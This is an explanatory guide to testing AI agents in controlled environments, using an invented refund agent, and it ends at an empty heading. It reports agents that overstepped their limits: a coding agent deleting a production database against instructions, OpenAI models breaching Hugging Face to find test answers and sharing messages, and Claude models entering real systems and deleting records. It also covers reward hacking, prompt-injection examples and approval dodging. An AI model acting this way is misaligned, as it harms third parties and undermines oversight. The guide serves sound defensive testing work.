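# Testing AI agents before production: normal, edge-case and adversarial scenarios in controlled environments

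## What an AI agent is and what it means to test one before release

An AI agent is a language model together with the software and tools that let it take actions over many steps. A chatbot returns text for a person to act on, while an agent can itself look up a record, edit a file, pay out money or send a message, then continue based on the result. Companies use agents to write software, do research, operate computer programs and answer customers.

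Production is the live setting, with real users, data and money. Testing an agent before release means running it on chosen tasks where its actions cannot affect production, and then judging what it did. Testers usually do this in a controlled environment, where they set the starting state, the tools and the agent's contact with the outside world.

### The agent loop

An agent works by repeating a short cycle. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and other agents follow much the same pattern. The software around the model first assembles a prompt containing the standing instructions, a list of the available tools with the arguments each one takes, and the user's request. It sends the prompt to the model, which returns either a final message or a request to call a tool. If the model requests a tool, the software, not the model,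 runs it. The software then adds the tool request and its result to the end of the prompt and sends the longer prompt back. The cycle ends when the model returns a message with no tool call.

Two features of this loop matter for testing. First, the result of a tool call goes into the same prompt as the instructions. Each item is labeled to show how much weight the model should give it, but the model still processes everything as one sequence of text, so it can follow a sentence in a customer's email as an instruction. Second, the prompt keeps growing, and a model can process only a limited amount of text at once. Codex therefore replaces the history with a shorter version when it passes a set length. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, warns that a shortening method tuned to keep what the task needs may drop a safety rule that has not come up yet.

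Testing an agent also involves more than testing its model. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (Ge, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a review of 355 papers, treats the agent as a whole software system because its behaviour depends on how the model, control code, tools and configuration work together. A new prompt or a changed tool can alter behaviour that the developers had already accepted. A test result therefore applies to one particular combination of parts, and a good score for the same model in a different agent is weak evidence about the agent being tested.

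### A refund agent

Take an invented online shop that gives an agent the job of answering refund requests by email. The agent has three tools: it can read orders, issue refunds and send email. The shop's written policy, which sits in the standing instructions, has these rules:

- The agent may refund an item within 30 days of delivery.
- A refund may not exceed what the customer paid for the item, and it goes back to the original means of payment.
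- Any refund above $100 needs approval from a member of staff.
- The agent may discuss an order only with the email address on that order.

Suppose the refund tool accepts any order number and any amount. The $100 limit then exists only in the prompt, and refunds stay within it only if the model follows the prompt. The agent could pay the same customer twice, refund the wrong order, or email one person's address and purchases to another. The shop might persuade a customer to return an overpayment, but it cannot retrieve personal information once the agent has emailed it.

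*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by Claude's developer Anthropic, defines the basic terms used in testing. A *task* is a single test case with set inputs and a criterion for success. In one task for the refund agent, the test database holds an order for a $40 kettle that arrived eight days ago, and the customer writes that the lid is cracked. The agent succeeds if the database ends up with exactly one refund of $40 against that order and the customer gets a confirmation. A *trial* is one run of the agent on the task. The *trajectory* is the full record of the trial, including messages, tool calls, tool results and any visible reasoning.

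The *outcome* is the state of the environment when the trial ends, which can differ from what the agent reports. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent ends by saying the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. Similarly, an email reading "your refund is on its way" is part of the refund agent's trajectory, and the refund record is part of the outcome. A *grader* is the code, model or person that decides whether the trial passed.

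### Why agents are harder to test than ordinary software

Conventional software testing assumes that the same input should give the same output, so a test that passed yesterday passes today unless somebody has changed something. This assumption does not hold for agents because a model samples its output from a range of possible continuations.

Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, measured how much agents vary when they repeat the same task. Six models that are now fairly old each ran 19 office-type tasks ten times. The tools were simulated and always gave the same result for the same call, so any difference between runs had to come from the model. The runs averaged 0.87 on a scale where 1 means the same tools in the same order every time. The models were less consistent in the arguments they passed to those tools, at 0.69, and their final messages matched word for word less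 than 5% of the time. When two runs diverged, they did so within the first two steps 60% of the time.

Yagubyan found that variation in an agent's choice of tools correlated with failure but variation in arguments did not, and calls variation in arguments benign. That is plausible for a contact search, where "Alice" and "alice" find the same person, but much less so for a refund, where the amount is an argument. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models, some released in 2026, partly on simulated customer-service tasks that involve charges and refunds. Wrong amounts were the most common violation across all the models.

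Turning down the randomness does not make agents consistent either. Rabanser and colleagues set the sampling temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is, to zero wherever a model allowed it. They ran every task five times, and agents that could solve a task often did not solve it in all five runs. Small differences in how servers carry out the arithmetic are enough to change what an agent does.

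This means that one passing trial proves little, and that a developer may not be able to reproduce a failure. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) adds that many different answers can be equally acceptable, so comparing the output with one expected answer does not work. A test has to allow for legitimate variation and still catch real failures, which is hard to specify.

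The risk of failure also grows with the number of steps. In the simplest model, each step goes wrong with probability ε, independently of the others, so the chance that all n steps go right is (1 − ε)^n. With a 1% error rate per step, an agent completes ten steps without error about 90% of the time and a hundred steps about 37% of the time. *The Horizon Gap* treats this formula as a useful baseline rather than a confirmed law, and suggests that real runs tend either to go fine or to go badly wrong.

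There is good evidence that the independence assumption is wrong. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, studied 2,518 runs in software engineering, computer use and biological data analysis, with human annotators marking the first mistake in each. After a first mistake, the agent still solved the task in only 30.5% of runs, and in 38.5% it never noticed the error at all. A step that followed a wrong step was roughly 11 to 14 times likelier to be wrong than a step that followed a correct one. (Some of that ratio may come from certain runs being harder throughout, which would bunch errors together without one causing the next.)

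Whether an agent recovered from a mistake depended heavily on feedback from its environment. Coding agents were poor at noticing their own mistakes but often recovered because the environment's responses exposed them. The refund agent would get little feedback of this kind. Suppose a customer has bought two kettles in separate orders and the agent opens the wrong order. The later steps all look fine, because the agent checks the date correctly, refunds the price correctly and writes a polite confirmation, and the refund tool reports success.

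An agent can also do damage on the way to a correct result. Rahman and colleagues describe a run in which an agent ran out of disk space while building a project and cleared the largest directory it could find. The build succeeded and the run counted as solved, but the directory had held the only copy of a long-running experiment. A test that checked only the requested result would miss this damage. Unlike a program that only computes an answer, an agent therefore needs to be tested in a setting where its side effects can do no harm and the tester can restore the starting state before the next trial.

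### From development to production

Software teams already keep unfinished work away from live systems by moving a program through a series of separate environments. Engineers write it and try it out in a development environment, often on their own machines. When they think it is ready, they copy it to a test environment, where automated checks and human testers look for faults. It then goes to an acceptance environment, which resembles the live system as closely as is practical, and the people who asked for the software check that it meets their needs. Many teams have a similar stage called staging. The program reaches production only after these stages, often gradually, starting with a small share of users. The number and names of the stages vary by company.

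The refund agent could follow the same route. In development, an engineer gives it a few sample emails and looks at what it does. The agent then goes through hundreds of trials in a test environment with invented orders, a refund service that moves no money and a mailbox that delivers nothing. For acceptance, the shop's own support staff write to it as customers would, while it works on a copy of the order system. In production, the refunds are real. If the model, prompt or a tool changes, the agent should go back to the test environment because, as Ge and colleagues note, the change may have altered behaviour that had already passed its tests.

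This arrangement protects production only if the environments are separate, and agents are more likely than ordinary programs to cross from one to the other. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a company that makes rental-management software. According to *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (Chandler, 2026), the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment when it hit a credential mismatch and tried to fix the problem on its own. It had instructions not to run destructive commands unless someone explicitly asked for them. The deletion took nine seconds, also destroyed the backups and led to a 30-hour outage, according to *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (OECD, 2026). An ordinary program would most likely have stopped with an error message, but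 an agent looks for a workaround and may find one its developers did not know about.

### Normal, edge-case and adversarial scenarios

Even with a separate environment to test in, testers still have to choose which situations to put in front of the agent. For ordinary programs, engineers can measure what fraction of the code their tests have run. That fraction means little for an agent, because most of its behaviour is not in the code, and Huo and colleagues report that there is no widely accepted substitute. Many testers instead sort their cases by type. OpenAI's *Evaluation best practices*, a guide for developers, recommends that test data include "typical cases, edge cases, and adversarial cases". The clearest way to distinguish these types is by how the input was chosen.

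A normal scenario represents how the agent is likely to be used. Ideally, the tester draws these scenarios from real requests or from a good guess at what the requests will be. The cracked kettle is a normal scenario because it is a common complaint, well inside the 30 days and well below $100.

In an edge-case scenario, the tester picks conditions at or beyond the limits of what the specification covers, but nobody is trying to make the agent fail. Suppose a customer abroad asks for a refund late on the 30th day after delivery, when it is already the 31st day where the shop is. The customer is honest, and the agent has to respond even though the policy has no rule about time zones.

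In an adversarial scenario, someone chooses the input to make the agent fail or do harm. For example, a buyer might write in an order's gift-message field that a manager has approved a $900 refund and the agent should issue it at once. The agent reads the message when it opens the order. This is a prompt injection, an attempt to redirect the agent by planting instructions in material it reads.

The division is a convention, and its categories overlap. OpenAI's guide names adversarial cases as a separate type but also lists jailbreak attempts (efforts to talk a model out of its rules) under edge cases. Anthropic's *Define success criteria and build evaluations* also includes harmful user input in its examples of edge cases. Rabanser and colleagues draw the line more strictly, measuring natural variation and accidental faults but not attacks. One team's pass rate on "edge cases" may therefore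 include hostile inputs that another team would report separately, and a reader has to look at the cases themselves to know.

Sometimes a text contains an instruction that nobody meant as an attack. OWASP, a non-profit that catalogues software security risks, gives an example in *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*. A company hides an instruction in a job description to catch applications written by AI. An applicant who doesn't know about it asks a language model to improve a résumé for the job, and the hidden instruction takes effect. *Agentic AI Security* (2025) also separates deliberate injection from accidental injection in ordinary use. For the refund agent, an innocent version would be a customer who forwards a courier's email containing the line "please refund in full and close the case", which the courier had written to its own claims department. This is an edge case because nobody is trying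 to mislead the agent, but a defence against injection would still have to handle it, since the words could be identical to an attacker's.

A test is harder to classify when the tester deliberately searches for harmless-looking inputs that lead to harm. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) studies unsafe actions that computer-use agents take in response to ordinary instructions, with no attacker present. Its method uses a language model to rewrite an instruction repeatedly, learning from each failed attempt, until the agent takes an unsafe action. The search is adversarial, but an honest user could create the same situation by accident. It makes most sense to classify such a case by the people in the scenario rather than the tester's motives, because testers are nearly always looking for failures. By that standard, it is an edge case even though the tester used an attacker's methods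 to find it.

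## How a controlled test environment is built and how it can fail

A test environment for an agent has to resemble production closely enough to give meaningful results while keeping the agent's actions away from production. These aims are in tension. In 2026, containment failed at several organisations that test agents professionally.

### The machine and the starting state

The tester usually begins by giving the agent's software its own machine, often a virtual machine, which is a complete computer simulated in software on a larger one. The tester can restrict what this machine connects to and delete it afterwards. This isolation, called the sandbox, is rarely total, because the language model normally runs on its developer's servers and the agent has to reach it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets rules for firms that run cybersecurity tests on its unreleased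 models. By default, the connection to the model should be the only one out of the sandbox, and the model's access key should stay outside.

How strong the sandbox must be depends on the agent's tools. A coding agent can run almost any program, so the sandbox must limit the effects of whatever it runs. The refund agent has only its three tools, so the most important thing is which systems they connect to. If the email tool is still connected to the shop's real mail server, running the agent in a virtual machine will not stop it from sending real emails.

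Next the tester fills, or seeds, the environment with a starting state. The cracked-kettle task needs a $40 order delivered eight days ago. The database should also contain other customers and orders, because otherwise the test can't catch the agent opening the wrong order or revealing another customer's address. The tester also has to set a fixed current date. If the tools use the real date, the order will pass the 30-day limit a few weeks after the task is written, and the right answer will change from a refund to a refusal even though nobody has edited the task.

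### Stand-ins for the tools

The agent then needs substitutes for the live order system, refund service and mailbox. The easiest to build is a recorded response, where the tester saves what the real tool once returned and plays it back. Its one advantage is that any difference between two trials must come from the agent.

A language model can also imitate the tool, making up a plausible reply to each call from a description of what the tool does. This takes little time to set up, and nothing real can break. Anthropic used a language model to simulate every tool call when it tested whether a model it had deliberately trained on flawed tasks would attack other systems.

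A working replica is ordinary software with its own database, written to behave like the real tool. For example, in τ-bench ("tau-bench"), a test for customer-service agents, the agent's tools read and change a database of airline bookings or shop orders, and the score depends on its final state. A read-only mirror gives the agent a current copy of the live data that it can search but not change. The most expensive option is a full staging copy, with every system connected as it is in production.

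| Stand-in | Cost | Refund-agent failures it can show | Failures it cannot show |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recorded responses | Very low, until the real tool changes | Wrong tool, wrong order number or wrong amount in a foreseen call | A second refund on the same order, because the recording still lists the order as unrefunded |
| Tool imitated by a language model | Low to set up, with a charge for every call | Bad reactions to rare replies, such as an odd error message | Anything that needs exact records, because the imitation may forget an earlier refund |
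| Working replica | Days or weeks of programming, plus upkeep | Double refunds, refunds on the wrong order, amounts above the limit, email to the wrong person | Faults caused by delays, failures and untidy data that the programmer left out |
| Read-only mirror | Moderate, plus privacy safeguards | Picking the wrong order from real, untidy records | Any failure that depends on an earlier refund having changed the records |
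| Full staging copy | Highest | Faults between systems, such as a confirmation sent before the payment company rejects the refund | Faults that only real customers or real traffic bring out |

For the refund agent, a working replica is the best place to start, since most of the agent's serious failures would be visible in the refund records or the outbox. But the replica has to copy the real tool's weaknesses too. The shop's refund tool accepts any amount, but a careful programmer might well add a check to the replica that rejects refunds above the purchase price. The agent could then try to overpay a customer in testing, receive an error, correct itself and pass, even though the same call would go through in production.

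### Simulated users

The refund agent also needs customers. A fixed script fails when the agent asks a question the scriptwriter did not foresee, so testers often have a second language model play the customer. In τ-bench, this model receives a written instruction with the customer's goal and constraints, then replies to the agent one message at a time. In a successor, τ²-bench, the simulated user can also act on the shared environment, much as a caller follows instructions from a help desk.

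For the kettle, the instruction might tell the simulated customer to ask for a refund, refuse a replacement and give the order number only when asked. The model playing the customer may not comply. If it gives the number in its first message, for example, the trial no longer tests whether the agent asks for it. *UserProxyBench* (2026) scores simulated users on whether they follow their instructions, separately from the agent. The most common failure it found barely affects the agent's score, so a normal pass rate is not evidence that the simulated customers followed their instructions.

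A simulated customer can also follow its instructions perfectly and still behave unlike a person. The best comparison so far is *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026). The study used 165 τ-bench tasks with the same agent and scoring, but replaced the simulated customer with 451 people recruited online, who played the customer from the same instructions. Three separate groups covered all the tasks, so the study could measure how much people differ from one another. It then compared 31 language models with the human participants.

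Their index is the average of six scores out of 100. Four concern the conversation: style, how the customer gives out information, how often they seek clarification, and how they react to mistakes. If a feature has the value M for the model and H for people, its score is 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H) × 100, so a model that uses polite phrases three times as often as people gets 50. The fifth score compares the agent's success rates with simulated and human customers, and the sixth compares the ratings they give it.

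People scored 92.7 against other people, while the best model, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. The simulated customers were too cooperative and too alike, and they tended to give all their information at the start. When an agent made a mistake, they changed course without complaint, whereas a person would have objected. The researchers call this an "easy mode" that raises the agent's success rate above what it achieves with people. More capable models did not reliably simulate customers more realistically.

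However, the index gives style as much weight as results, and a shop that judges its agent by refund records should care mostly about results, where the gap is narrower. Averaged over tasks grouped by difficulty, the agent's success rate with DeepSeek-V3.1 as the customer differed from its rate with people by about 12 percentage points, compared with about 8 between groups of people. The human participants were also acting out problems they didn't have, so real customers may differ from the simulated ones by more than this. The models in the study are fairly old now.

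Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison in *Lost in Simulation*, using τ-bench's shop tasks and participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Simulated customers made the agent look better than it was on moderately difficult tasks and worse on hard ones. The simulated customers were the worst substitutes for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English. Changing the model that played the customer moved the agent's success rate by up to 9 points, so a shop comparing two versions of its agent should use the same simulated customer for both.

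It is unclear whether purpose-built simulators solve the problem. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes models trained on real conversations to play the user, and reports that this added realism makes assistants appear to perform substantially worse. But the four specialised models in the comparison with 451 people scored between 46.9 and 67.2, below most of the general-purpose ones.

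Even checking a simulator is hard. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) planted ten faults in simulated users, such as a changed goal, a dropped requirement or a willingness to approve broken work. Of three existing evaluation methods, two caught six faults and one caught five. All three missed a simulated user that favoured one agent over others, although this changed the agents' ranking. The team's own method caught all ten, but the result is less impressive because the team also chose the faults.

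That study concerned people building documents and apps with an agent, but a similar fault could occur in a refund test if the simulated customer thanked the agent for refunding the wrong kettle. The shop should therefore judge the agent by the refund records rather than the simulated customer's satisfaction. It should also read some of the conversations and have its own staff play the customer in some of the trials.

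### Logging and resetting

The tester should save the trajectory of every trial. The tools and the network should also keep logs, somewhere the agent cannot write to, because a trajectory shows what the agent asked for but not always what happened next.

Recorded reasoning can help explain a failure. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes a trial of agents that helped people apply for social assistance. The agents often included personal details that the application did not need. Their reasoning showed that they sometimes judged the details relevant and sometimes assumed they had to pass on everything they had received. Likewise, the shop would want to know why an agent put a customer's full purchase history into a refund email.

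After each trial, the tester restores the starting state. Otherwise the second trial of the kettle task would begin with an order that the agent has already refunded. A good agent would then refuse to refund it again, and the test would count the refusal as a failure.

The reset between trials has to cover everything the agent can write to, including mailboxes, notes and any service that several trials share. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes agents that were each meant to work alone on their own task but left messages for one another in a shared service, passing on discoveries and dividing up work. This ruins the measurement even if no harm follows, because the trials are no longer independent.

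### Realism against safety

IMDA advises organisations to test agents in a setting that mirrors production as closely as possible, with outside services that behave as they would after release. It also advises them to weigh that realism against the risk of giving an agent access too early to tools that affect the real world. These aims conflict because much of the realism comes from connecting to real services. For example, the easiest way to get a refund service with authentic delays and error messages is to connect to the real one.

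Realism can make a test considerably more useful. In another of IMDA's examples, Google and Singaporean government agencies had an agent test the safety of real chatbots, some of them in a staging environment. Slow pages and usage limits, which a simple replica might not have had, let them see whether the agent could cope, for instance by refreshing a session or retrying a prompt.

Irregular, which builds cybersecurity tests for AI companies, makes a similar case for internet access in *Addressing Recent Incidents*. It argues that a simulated attack without the internet is sometimes too unrealistic to be useful, since real attackers use the internet. That argument has some force when the purpose is to find out how dangerous a model could be, but very little for a refund agent, which doesn't need the open internet to do its job. Many payment companies also offer a test mode in which the interface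 works normally but no money moves, so the shop can get much of the realism with little risk.

### Test runs that reached live systems in 2026

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of its production systems. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the agent reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no tampering with the public models and datasets. It closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the credentials. It did not yet know whose agent it was.

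Five days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the intruder was a group of its own models. They were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, in an environment with no direct internet access, and searched Hugging Face for the answers. They also compromised part of OpenAI's research infrastructure, though OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data.

OpenAI already monitored its models' reasoning in many training runs and most internal coding work, but not in these tests. It judges that its current monitoring system would have raised an alarm more than a day before the breach. One of its teams had seen agents get onto the internet without permission in late May, but the people who handled a related problem in July did not grasp what that meant. The company has since tightened isolation and now requires monitoring of the models' reasoning in tests of its most capable models with tools.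 For the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a review of 141,006 test runs found three incidents, spanning six runs, in which a Claude model gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. In September Anthropic reported a fourth incident, from January, which the first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity.

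In all four cases the prompt told the model that it had no internet access, and in all four it did, because of a mistake in environments that Irregular had supplied. The models had no barrier to break through. The damage varied:

- In four runs of one test, the model took credentials and reached a production database at a real company. The July report mentions several hundred rows of data, and the September one adds that the model deleted records.
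- A malicious software package that a model published ran on 15 real systems, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's infrastructure.
- A model broke into a third company's internet-facing application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.
- In the January case, the model viewed one person's private information and changed system settings, according to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’*.

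In the first of these cases, Irregular invented a company for the model to attack, and the company's name matched a real website. Irregular attributes this to human oversight, but also says that the site was little known and that new sites can appear after a test is written. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* quotes the computer scientist Alan Woodward, who objects that these are three different explanations and only one can be the cause. The remedy depends on the cause, since rechecking names before every run would not help if the original check was careless. Irregular did not give a total number of incidents, but OpenAI and Meta have each also reported one in its tests.

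A mistake in the setup only partly explains the incidents. In July Anthropic described them as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, because the models kept stating that the systems were simulated. By September it had withdrawn that interpretation. Its researchers had replayed parts of the malicious-package run with clearer signs that the internet was real, and the model mostly continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. The company now thinks the models interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue, and were reckless in pursuing the task. It still believes properly sealed environments would have prevented all four incidents.

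The UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave agents internet access during a hacking exercise. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of the exercise in July 2026. In ten of them, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. The most serious was an attempt to get malicious code into a public software project, which a human reviewer refused. The institute found no resulting harm, and now grants internet access only when there is a reason to.

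These were all hacking tests, in which the models were instructed to attack something and ran without their usual safeguards. OpenAI later found that its models could be more than a hundred times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym when they ran with the instructions and software of its public product. A refund agent is therefore unlikely to behave like this. But the PocketOS agent had only a routine task, and it still got from staging to the production database. For most companies, an access path left open by mistake is a bigger worry than an agent that breaks out of its test environment.

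Such failures are also easy to miss. They occurred in six of 141,006 runs, so someone reading 1,000 of those transcripts at random would have had roughly a 4% chance of finding one. Irregular adds that the incidents usually came late, often hundreds of steps into a run. A few uneventful practice runs therefore prove very little about an environment, so the tester has to examine it directly.

### Checking the environment before the agent enters it

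The tester should check outside connections first by listing every address the environment needs, blocking the rest, and then trying to get out from inside. At the shop, the tester could issue a $1 refund and confirm that nothing changes in the live payment account, then send an email to an address the shop owns and confirm that it never arrives. Anthropic tells its testing partners to verify the isolation before every evaluation. They should also have the model under test look for weaknesses, under close supervision and with instructions to stop and report if it finds a way out. The check has to include whatever the permitted services can reach, since blocking direct internet access was not enough in OpenAI's environment.

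Credentials need a separate search, because copied configuration files and databases often contain live keys. Production should reject every key in the test environment, so that an agent that finds a route to the live refund service cannot use them to issue a refund.

Invented names should not match anything real. If a made-up customer has an ordinary-looking email address, it may belong to a real person, who could then receive a refund confirmation meant for the test. Irregular now recommends checking invented names again before each run, because people register new web addresses all the time. For email and web addresses, it is simpler to use endings that internet standards reserve for this kind of use, such as ".test" and ".example", which nobody can register.

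Instructions should forbid actions outright rather than describe them as impossible. Anthropic contrasts "You should not access the internet" with "You do not have internet access". If an agent given the second instruction finds that it does have access, it has a reason to treat whatever it reaches as part of the exercise. The first instruction still applies in that case. Anthropic also wants each run to have a monitor that knows these limits and ends the run when the agent crosses one.

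Finally, the tester should confirm that each task has a solution, ideally by solving it by hand with the agent's own tools and checking that the grader accepts the result. ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the Hugging Face incident, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed in their shared messages. In some of UK AISI's runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed, although agents also overstepped in runs where the prompt was sound. In Anthropic's January case, the model accidentally disabled its target and then tried eight times to end the task, according to SC Media. It had no working way to stop and went looking for another target.

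An agent needs a way to give up that the grader accepts. Suppose a customer is owed a $140 refund, which requires staff approval, but nobody answers the staff address in the test environment. The agent cannot finish the job within the rules. It may wait, tell the customer there will be a delay, or avoid the approval by issuing two $70 refunds. The shop would want to know if the agent split the refund, but if it meant to test an ordinary approval, it should have had someone reply from the staff address.

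## How a test run is judged

When a trial ends, the tester must decide from the trajectory, the logs and the final state of the database whether the agent passed. Software testers call the source of the right answer the test oracle. For a program that adds up invoices, the oracle can be a stored total. An agent's task often has no single right result to store, a difficulty known as the oracle problem.

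### Many correct runs and some unclear ones

Two agents can handle the cracked kettle differently and both be correct. One reads the order, refunds $40 and writes two lines, while the other asks for the order number, reads the order twice and writes a long apology. Huo and colleagues suggest testing for properties that should hold in every acceptable run. For the refund agent, the refunds on an item should never add up to more than its price, and rewording the customer's email should not change the amount.

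This works only if the written policy settles what the agent should do. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* describes a τ²-bench task in which a distressed airline customer wants to change a basic economy booking. The policy forbids changing basic economy flights, so the expected response is to refuse. But the policy also lets any customer change cabin. Claude Opus 4.5 proposed upgrading the cabin first and then changing the flights, and the benchmark scored this as a failure. Anthropic considers the solution legitimate and better for the customer, but notes that finding a clever way around an intended limit could count as reward hacking, or gaming the rules, in other contexts.

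Whether it was a better solution depends on what the airline wanted, which the policy doesn't specify. Cao (2026), in *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, found that 7 of the 50 airline tasks had more than one defensible answer, some because of the same gap. A later version, τ³-bench, revised 29 of the 50 tasks but left the policy unchanged. As a result, upgrading first and then changing the flights is now right in one task and wrong in another. Cao would add a clarifying sentence to the policy instead, which seems clearly better.

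The benchmark's shop policy had gaps too, but they did not affect scores because the tools rejected the doubtful actions. The refund agent's tool accepts anything, so the agent's policy has to be written more carefully. Suppose a customer returns two $70 kettles from one order. Any refund above $100 needs approval, but the policy does not specify whether the two refunds count together. Before the shop can grade this case, it has to decide whether they do and tell the agent.

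### What each kind of grader can get wrong

An outcome check passes or fails a run based on the final state of the database and the outbox. It takes few resources and gives the same verdict every time, but it can be too strict about form. *WorkBench Revisited* (2026) describes ten tasks in which the prompt showed the line breaks in an email as a backslash and the letter n, while the answer key had real line breaks. An agent that copied the text faithfully failed all ten. An outcome check can also be too lenient. *Veritas* (2026) tested graders by feeding them altered solutions. In the coding benchmark DeepSWE, the graders for 36 of 106 tasks gave full marks to the reference solution with one piece missing.

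An assertion about the trajectory checks the recorded tool calls against one rule. In *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents*, Kohl, Kruse and colleagues (2026) store each action as a timestamped entry. Automated tests search these entries and stop a release if an expected call is missing. Such checks matter because, as Red Hat points out, an agent can say "I can't do that" and still call the tool.

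These assertions usually err by rejecting good runs. Microsoft gives the example of a test that requires four tool calls in a fixed order, so it fails an agent that opens the support ticket first or retries a read after a temporary error. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026) applied 20 policy rules to 456 customer-service runs. In 452 of them (99%), the agent broke a rule against putting text and a tool call in the same message, so a tester who failed every run with a violation would have rejected these runs over formatting. The agent did not change an account before identifying the customer in any of the 456 runs.

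Anthropic therefore advises grading what the agent produced rather than the path it took. This is right when the agent is free to choose its route, but some rules require steps to happen in a set order. Approval has to come before the refund, for example, so the tester must check that it did.

A model judge takes the trajectory, the policy and a written rubric, and returns a verdict, preferably with reasons. It can assess things that code handles badly, such as whether an email explains a refusal clearly. But *Veritas* reports that the judge used by the benchmark MCP-Atlas changed its verdict on identical input in 72 of 500 tasks, and rejected a correct paraphrase in 47. Anthropic recommends using a separate judge for each criterion and letting the judge answer "Unknown". In *ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether agents stay within their permitted scope, the judge must cite the offending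 tool call and the clause it breaks, and cannot overrule a violation that code has already confirmed.

Human reviewers work from the same material and can notice problems that nobody thought to write a check for. But they are slow and expensive, and they get tired and disagree with one another, so it makes sense to use them mainly for doubtful cases and checking the other graders.

### A full set of checks for one refund

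Suppose a customer writes from the address on the order to say that a $140 coffee machine, delivered 12 days ago, is leaking. The refund needs approval, and a simulated staff member grants it when the agent asks.

| Check | Evidence | Grader |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The order has exactly one refund, for $140, to the original card | Refund records | Code |
| No other order or refund record has changed | Database before and after | Code |
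| The agent asked staff to approve this order and this amount | Outbox | Code |
| The customer has an email confirming $140 | Outbox | Code |
| The email answers the complaint clearly | Outbox | Model judge |
| **Must not occur:** a refund call before approval, even if the tool rejects it | Tool-call log and staff mailbox | Code |
| **Must not occur:** a refund call for another order or amount, such as two payments of $70 | Tool-call log | Code |
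| **Must not occur:** order details sent to anyone except the customer and staff | Outbox | Code, then a model judge for paraphrased details |
| **Must not occur:** a confirmation sent before the refund exists | Timestamps | Code |
| **Must not occur:** a promise or rule that the policy does not contain | All emails | Model judge |

The agent is allowed to read the order before or after it writes to staff, so no check covers the sequence of those two steps. It is also allowed to repeat a refund call after a timeout, as long as only one refund results.

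The trial passes only if every check does, because a kind email does not make up for an unauthorised payment. Anthropic recommends partial credit, reasoning that an agent that identifies the problem but fails to issue the refund is better than one that fails at once. The shop can record the result of each check separately to show which parts of a failed trial went right.

Before using the checks, the shop should try them on runs it already knows should pass or fail. One should be a run in which the agent pays the $140 refund before asking for approval. This run ends with the same refund record as a correct one, so a grader that looked only at the refund would pass it.

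### How often a good outcome hides a broken rule

*BizAgentBench* (Zhao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 50 tasks based on the procedures of a payments company. Code checks whether the agent reached the goal, followed the rules along the way and left protected records alone. A run succeeds only if it passes all three checks. For example, if an account holds $60 and must never fall below $20, an agent that pays out the full $60 fails even if a later refund restores the balance.

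Claude Opus 5 reached the goal in 64.0% of its runs and broke no rules in those runs, though it attempted each task only once. GPT-6 Sol reached the goal in 64.7% of its runs, or 61.3% when runs that broke a rule are excluded. For the smaller Qwen3.8-27B, excluding those runs lowered the rate from 42.0% to 32.7%, so more than a fifth of its apparent successes involved a violation. In eight of those 14 runs with violations, the model tried to act before getting approval and the system refused, whereas the shop's refund tool would have paid the refund.

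An earlier study, *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026), found far more hidden violations, in 27% to 78% of three models' successes on τ-bench. But it tested older models, used a model as the judge, and also counted false statements to the customer, such as an invented policy or a wrong price. These are real failures for a refund agent, but the two sets of figures don't measure the same thing.

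The trajectory also shows wasted work. In BizAgentBench, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash averaged 191.3 tool calls per run, against 111.8 in the reference runs. Nearly all the excess came from looking things up. It made 111 database queries, against 59 in the reference runs, but about the same number of business operations. GLM-5.3-Flash had the same success rate with 118.3 calls. A limit on calls would still be a poor pass criterion. Zhao and colleagues calculated that capping each run at twice the reference count would have cut DeepSeek's success rate from 43.3% to 26.7%. It is better to report the number of calls separately, as a measure of efficiency.

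### Faulty tasks and graders in published benchmarks

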